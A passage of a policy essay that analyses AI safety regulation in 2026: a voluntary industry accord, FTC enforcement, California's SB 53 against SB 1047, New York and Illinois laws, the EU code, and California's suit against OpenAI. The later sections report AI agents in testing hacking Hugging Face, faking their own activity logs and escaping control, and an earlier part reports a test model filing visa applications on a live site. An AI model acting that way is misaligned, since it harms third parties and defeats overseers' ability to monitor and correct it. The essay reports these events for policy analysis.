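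The official's reading overlooks a firmer sentence. After describing the four layers, the companies wrote that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not anyone requires it, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). They also accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law later.

AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a newsletter post, argues that every signatory already had all four layers, so the accord cost them nothing and would hurt smaller competitors if it ever became law. Supporters of SB 1047 also argued that companies already followed such practices, but the post makes this a complaint about the companies. The claim probably gives them too much credit. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that on 3 December the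 signatories met Trump's officials and agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the month, which suggests that not all of them already had both. They also agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The White House said only that each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by then.

Most of the other activity since September has concerned incidents, which the four layers cover only as problems for the company to fix. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump had just created, responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately. According to Hoefer, the Force then put Emil Michael, a defense official, in charge of designing a reporting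 process, and three federal agencies published voluntary advice on handling incidents the next day. The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

### Whether publicity gives the accord teeth

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, likes the accord partly because it thinks the companies made it enforceable by making it public. It argues that if a company fails to do what it announced, the FTC can punish it for misleading people.

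The argument is stronger than the accord's wording suggests. "Committed to doing this" is a claim about the present, and it would be false if a company had no plan to hire an auditor. The companies also made it easier to show that the claim matters to consumers. They wrote that safe development "builds trust with customers and the public", and Mark Zuckerberg posted that the accord "should give people more confidence" in each lab's technology.

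How well this would work varies across the four layers. Whether a company has an outside auditor is a yes-or-no question, but whether its controls are "robust" is a matter of judgment, and Cato itself asks who would decide. The best evidence for the FTC may be whatever the companies announce at the December deadline. If a company says it has hired an independent auditor but has hired a consultant who reviews only its press releases, it has made an ordinary false statement, and the accord would hardly matter to the case.

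Even a successful case would probably end in an order like Wyndham's, with fines only if the company broke it later. Cato also worries that the government could use undefined duties as an excuse to punish companies it dislikes, and it cites the administration's treatment of Anthropic. A vague promise is hard to enforce in court, but it still gives officials plenty of room to pressure a company outside court.

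The accord might matter more in negligence cases. Cato suggests that judges could treat it as industry custom, which could affect even developers that never signed. A jury could then ask why a new company had no outside auditor when six larger ones had promised to use one. This would take years and require at least one lawsuit.

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, said that "self-regulation efforts by big tech have been a proven failure" and called on Congress to help regulate AI, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). Her doubts deserve some weight because she used the same power to police deception that Cato's argument relies on, though she has long favored stricter rules for large technology companies.

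The FTC is already investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, but its inquiry began weeks before anyone signed the accord, so it isn't enforcing that agreement. On 14 October it sent both companies civil investigative demands, which are legally binding requests for evidence that can come before a lawsuit. Curi reported that each ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. The request for marketing materials suggests the agency is comparing what the companies said with what they did. It plans to question senior executives and send demands to outside AI organisations. At the end of October, Baker Botts still expected the executives to testify.

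FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, has warned that AI companies may be using safety concerns to lobby for rules that shut out competitors. He has also suggested that developers should pay for the harm when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests hack someone, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. He could pursue such a case even if the developer had broken no promise, because the FTC can also sue over "unfair" practices, meaning those that cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits.

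### An industry standards body

The promise to meet and set standards could lead to something more formal. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and head of the task force, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security.

The best-known American example of industry self-regulation is FINRA, which polices stockbrokers. It can fine or expel brokers, and this works because federal law requires most of them to belong to FINRA and a government agency supervises it. An AI industry body without legal backing could expel a developer, but the developer could keep training models. The body's founders would also have to be careful about antitrust law, which competitors may break by agreeing on how fast to develop their products.

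Even a weak standards body could make promises easier to enforce, because it would have to define "robust." A company that falsely claimed to meet the standard would be making a statement that the FTC could check. The FTC has also acted against a certifier, TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites. In 2014 TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly reviews it claimed to do. An AI auditor that approved models without examining them would face the same risk.

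### Whether enforcement teaches companies to promise less

All of these laws punish companies for what they said, so a company that says nothing is mostly safe from them. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that investors can't sue for securities fraud over pure silence. If regulators or customers make a company pay for breaking an ambitious promise, its lawyers will tell it to make a more modest one next time, and companies that never promised anything will have a reason to keep it that way.

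After the 2002 ruling, Nike withheld its corporate responsibility report and said less publicly about its factories. But in 2005, after the settlement, it published a new report and the names and addresses of more than 700 supplier factories, far more than it had disclosed before the lawsuit. Customers and activists were still asking about the factories, and a list of addresses is easy to get right.

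The evidence from AI companies is thinner. The accord's repeated use of "should" fits the theory, but politicians and executives would probably have worded a one-page statement loosely anyway. The same companies agreed to fixed dates in December, seven weeks after the FTC had demanded files from two of them, which counts against the theory. But the White House was pressing them hard by then, so this doesn't show what they would do if left alone. When Anthropic gave up its unconditional pledge to pause, it blamed competition and never mentioned lawsuits.

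It also matters which promises would disappear. If ten developers promised to retest their models every three months and three of them didn't, the possibility of fines might lead those three to withdraw the promise, along with two careful developers afraid of missing a date. The public would have five promises left but could believe all of them, whereas before it couldn't tell which three were false. But the two careful developers would no longer have a public commitment to point to when someone inside wanted to skip a test. Anthropic thought in 2024 that having one to point to was one of the main benefits of making commitments in advance.

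## What happened when narrower laws wrote the practices down

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics to recommend a better approach. In June 2025 the group recommended one it called "trust, but verify", and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on it. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

SB 53 is the closest this dispute has come to an experiment. Wiener kept the practices that companies had promised to follow and dropped most of the provisions they had attacked in their 2024 letters. If the companies gave their real reasons in those letters, most of the opposition should have gone away.

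The new law contains the supporters' old argument. In the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, the legislature found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public. *What They Are Saying*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, says more directly that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments".

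### What SB 53 requires

The law covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to spot dangerous abilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using a model internally. The company chooses what to say about each one. In the novice test described earlier, a developer could set its trigger for adding a filter at 10 points or at 30 and comply either way. It could also later change the trigger, as long as it published the revised framework and its reasons within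 30 days.

The risks covered are somewhat larger than under SB 1047. A "catastrophic risk" is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage.

With each new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, every three months unless it proposes another reasonable schedule. Developers of any size have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

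Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation and apply only to large developers. A startup that trained a huge model on investors' money would have to publish a short report on basic facts such as the model's release date and intended uses, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so. Employees can sue over retaliation, but the new protection covers only those whose work deals with the risk of critical safety incidents. SB 1047 would have protected all employees and contractors.

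| Issue | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm; the Attorney General could seek damages | No new liability for harm; existing law still applies |
| Audits | Yearly independent audit, with a redacted public report | None; the company describes how it uses outside assessors |
| Content of plans | Tests and safeguards that meet a reasonable-care standard | Ten subjects; the company decides what to do about each |
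| Pre-harm enforcement | Court orders, but no fines without harm or an imminent threat | Fines whether or not anyone is hurt |
| Honesty about plans | No general ban on misleading statements beyond existing law | Ban on materially false or misleading statements, except reasonable ones made in good faith |

The fourth row is surprising because Anthropic endorsed SB 53 even though it brought back fines without harm. Pre-harm enforcement had been Anthropic's main complaint in July 2024, and the legislature removed such fines from SB 1047 partly to satisfy it. But under SB 53 the Attorney General can seek fines if a company broke its own plan, hid an incident or misled the public, not because the plan was too weak. So Anthropic seems to have objected to officials judging its precautions, and much less to when they could act.

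The sums are also far smaller. In the earlier example of a developer with $100 million of computing costs, a one in fifty chance of losing under SB 1047 added either $200,000 or $10.2 million to expected costs, depending on existing law. The same chance of losing over one violation of SB 53 adds at most $20,000. SB 53 doesn't define how to count violations, but a company that skipped four quarterly summaries would probably owe no more than $4 million, which is under 1 percent of any large developer's revenue.

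### Who still objected

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. It preferred federal rules but thought AI would advance before the federal government acted. It contrasted SB 53's disclosure requirements with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before, a phrase that describes the early drafts of SB 1047 better than the final text, which let companies write their own plans. Anthropic also wanted to go further than SB 53 by having developers give more detail about their tests and letting regulators update the rules, although in 2024 it had been wary of giving a new state agency much authority.

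OpenAI didn't endorse SB 53. In August 2025 it had asked California to accept the European code or a federal agreement as a substitute for state rules (OpenAI 2025), and it got a small part of this. The Office of Emergency Services may name a federal standard that developers can follow instead of SB 53's incident rules. The standard must be at least as strict, and a developer that chooses it and then fails to meet it violates state law. This fixes the main weakness of OpenAI's request, which would have treated companies as compliant once they signed the code or agreement. After Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI welcomed having a way to align with federal rules and repeated that it wanted national ones.

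Meta, which had fought SB 1047 hardest over open models, called SB 53 a step towards balanced regulation. This was to be expected from its 2024 letter, because SB 53 has no shutdown requirement and doesn't make a developer responsible for what other people do with a downloaded copy of its model, beyond requiring the developer to follow its own framework. Google, another opponent of SB 1047, left most of the public argument to trade associations.

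Business groups such as the Chamber of Commerce still opposed the bill, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. They still wanted federal rules, and their coalition also complained that the bill focused on large developers and overlooked smaller ones with equally capable models. In 2024 the same coalition had warned about the effect of regulation on small companies. The new complaint is reasonable in itself and closer to Newsom's veto message, but a bill that addressed it would have had to cover startups too.

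Andreessen Horowitz also kept criticizing SB 53. Collin McCune, its head of government affairs, granted that the bill had thoughtful provisions for startups, but objected that it regulated how companies develop AI, which he thought would squeeze out startups and entrench the biggest firms. It is hard to see how a law with a $500 million revenue threshold would do that. The firm's more consistent position is that the state should punish harmful uses of AI and leave development alone, which no version of SB 53 could have satisfied.

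Objections about liability, vague standards and open models faded, and SB 53 had addressed all three. Companies still argued in nearly every statement that the federal government should write the rules, an objection no state bill can meet. OpenAI and Meta had both made that argument at least as strongly against SB 1047, but neither campaigned for a veto of SB 53 the way OpenAI had lobbied in 2024. Their preference for federal rules was probably real, but not strong enough to make them seek a veto.

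### New York and Illinois

New York's version, the RAISE Act, started out closer to SB 1047. The text that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. In October, MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, described it as similar to the final SB 53. That description understated the deployment ban. MultiState was more accurate in suggesting that New York's governor, who can ask for amendments before signing, might use that power to bring the two laws together and weaken the "patchwork" argument.

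Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after the legislature's leaders agreed to rewrite it on California's model. The rewrite removed the ban on release and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The act kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California, and takes effect in January 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support while asking for a federal law. By the time Hochul signed, a political action committee funded by Andreessen Horowitz and by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had announced that it would try to keep Alex Bores, the act's author, out of Congress. Brockman gave the money personally, but voters would struggle to reconcile his donation with OpenAI's support for the bill.

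Illinois went further than either state with SB 315, which requires outside audits from 2028. The companies had never jointly promised yearly audits, so OpenAI's endorsement of the bill is better evidence than support for SB 53 that it would accept requirements beyond its existing practices. But the audit requirement places little burden on companies in 2026, and Congress could override the Illinois law before the audits begin.

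California's 2026 auditing measures, SB 813 and AB 1405, came from older proposals. SB 813 began in 2025 as a plan for state-approved private bodies to certify models, giving certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm. Certification would have let developers know before a disaster that a court was likely to find their precautions adequate, an assurance SB 1047 did not provide. AB 1405 began as a register of AI auditors with a way for the public to report misconduct, which addresses the worry that auditors will compete to offer the easiest audit. Neither proposal forces a company to hire an auditor.

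### The European code

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to do this, and a developer that doesn't sign it has to show regulators that it complies by some other means.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond the AI Act.

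The safety chapter is considerably more demanding than SB 53. Signers agree to judge whether a model's risks are acceptable before going ahead with it, and usually to bring in independent evaluators. They send their reports to a regulator, which can ask for changes. Wiener's office pointed out that companies file their European plans privately. Their SB 53 plans are public, though less detailed.

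Google and OpenAI opposed a California bill that would have let a court review their plans, but later accepted a regulator that does so in Europe. The simplest explanation is that the AI Act was already law. Refusing the code would not have freed either company from the Act's duties, whereas opposing SB 1047 might have kept that bill's duties from becoming law. Meta had the same incentive to sign and still refused, which fits its 2024 complaint about having to meet standards it couldn't predict and its more general dislike of others judging its models.

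### How much their acceptance is worth

Companies may have accepted SB 53 because it requires so little of them. Brookings, a think tank, observed that much of the law codifies practices that major companies "already claim to follow". Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, written from a free-market viewpoint, praises this light approach of requiring disclosure and incident reports instead of rigid technical rules.

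People who wanted a stronger law viewed the same facts less favorably. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that the bill had lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) quotes Newsom as saying that the law "does a little, not enough". The group's main criticism is that the state has no systematic way to check whether a company is following its framework, and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

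A company might also support a mild law to avoid a harsher one. This motive is hard to rule out for SB 53, because in 2025 the companies had good reason to think that California would pass some law. Supporting the narrow bill was then a better option for them than fighting it and perhaps facing a broader one the next year. OpenAI's support for audits in Illinois seems less like an attempt to avoid a harsher law, but by 2026 the company may also have expected audits to become mandatory whatever it did.

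Support for SB 53 is only weak evidence that a company wanted to be held to its commitments, although opposition would have been strong evidence that it didn't, since the law imposed few other burdens.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and more than a dozen other contributors (2026), defends SB 53's modest design. It argues that legislators who act too early may entrench bad rules and those who wait may act too late, so SB 53 makes companies produce evidence that later laws can use. On this account, SB 53 should be judged by whether it has produced any evidence. Some of the contributors now work for Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives companies' reports under the law, so they have both useful knowledge and a stake in the conclusion.

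### Compliance since January 2026

One early effect was that companies began writing documents to comply with the law. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. Two months later it dropped its unconditional pledge to pause, which was in the voluntary document.

A developer can get around a law that holds companies to their own words by putting what it is sure of doing in the legal document and its ambitions in a separate scaling policy. This separation might not work under SB 53, which defines a framework as a company's documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, because a prosecutor could argue that a scaling policy fits that definition too. The law's ban on misleading statements also covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, wherever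 it says it. But neither rule stops a company from openly changing its policy.

The first public accusation came in February 2026, when a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Fortune (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI told the magazine it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". The state has not announced any finding.

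Under a voluntary framework, that disagreement would have ended with the spokesperson's statement. SB 53 made it a possible violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million. The law also gave OpenAI a reason to word its next framework more cautiously, since the company would have to defend its compliance with what it wrote.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether developers are reporting incidents. CalMatters (2025) reported before the law took effect that incident reports are exempt from public records requests and that legislators may receive redacted copies. The first anonymised yearly summary is due in 2027. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

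### The incident that fell below the threshold

At a hearing about OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. It had looked like the kind of event the law was meant to cover.

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them, tampering with or stealing a model's weights and losing control of a model, count only if someone is killed or hurt. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

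The fourth is closer, because it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to METR's investigation. They did this during an evaluation, but it was designed to measure hacking, so a lawyer could argue that an exception for tests of deception doesn't apply. The state could still have answered that the episode didn't materially raise catastrophic risk. Its office told Mission Local only that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

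A report within 15 days would have added little about the hack itself, because OpenAI announced it on 21 July, about a week after it ended. Earlier signs matter more, such as the irregular activity that OpenAI has acknowledged detecting in May. The outside investigators it let in covered only 18 days in June and July, and agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked.

Wiener, who was running for Congress and had an obvious interest in being right, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He was probably right about reporting, because the bill's definition of a safety incident included models that acted on their own and raised the risk of critical harm, and it didn't require an injury. It is much less certain that the bill would have prevented the hack, since an auditor checking a company's compliance once a year could easily have missed a flaw in one test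 environment. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the eight members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, said they had no regrets.

In late August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, says the company had opposed the law, though its 2025 letter had not asked for a veto. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that OpenAI now wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted better protection against models that get around a company's internal controls.

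OpenAI was asking the state to require roughly what the company had just begun doing. Bengio's argument that the law should also bind competitors became much more attractive to OpenAI once it was paying for precautions that its rivals might skip.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the hack. His two claims use older laws, the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers a whole community. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and that it broke its own internal policies. An unfair competition claim can rest on violations of other statutes, so SB 53 could still play a part in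 the case.

Bonta sued OpenAI under older laws instead of SB 53, even though SB 53 allows larger fines. It allows up to $1 million per violation, while he is seeking $2,500 per violation for each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The older laws let him attack the testing itself, and ask a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits. SB 53's penalty provision does none of this. If OpenAI's framework didn't promise a particular protection, he can't use SB 53 to argue that a careful company would have had it.

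OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major lab had identified, and he pointed to the reports and new safeguards the company had published, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, and that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had reported these incidents to the state, but SB 53's reporting system is confidential, so most people would never have heard of them through it.

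In 2024 the industry argued that existing law was enough and that "reasonable care" was too vague. OpenAI now has to defend itself under existing law, against a nuisance claim that asks a court to weigh the social value of its testing against the danger. That test is at least as vague as the standard in SB 1047, and it lacks the bill's list of factors for a court to consider. The Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) that Bonta called the hack "the predictable result" of a culture that put growth ahead of safety. No court has yet ruled on either claim.
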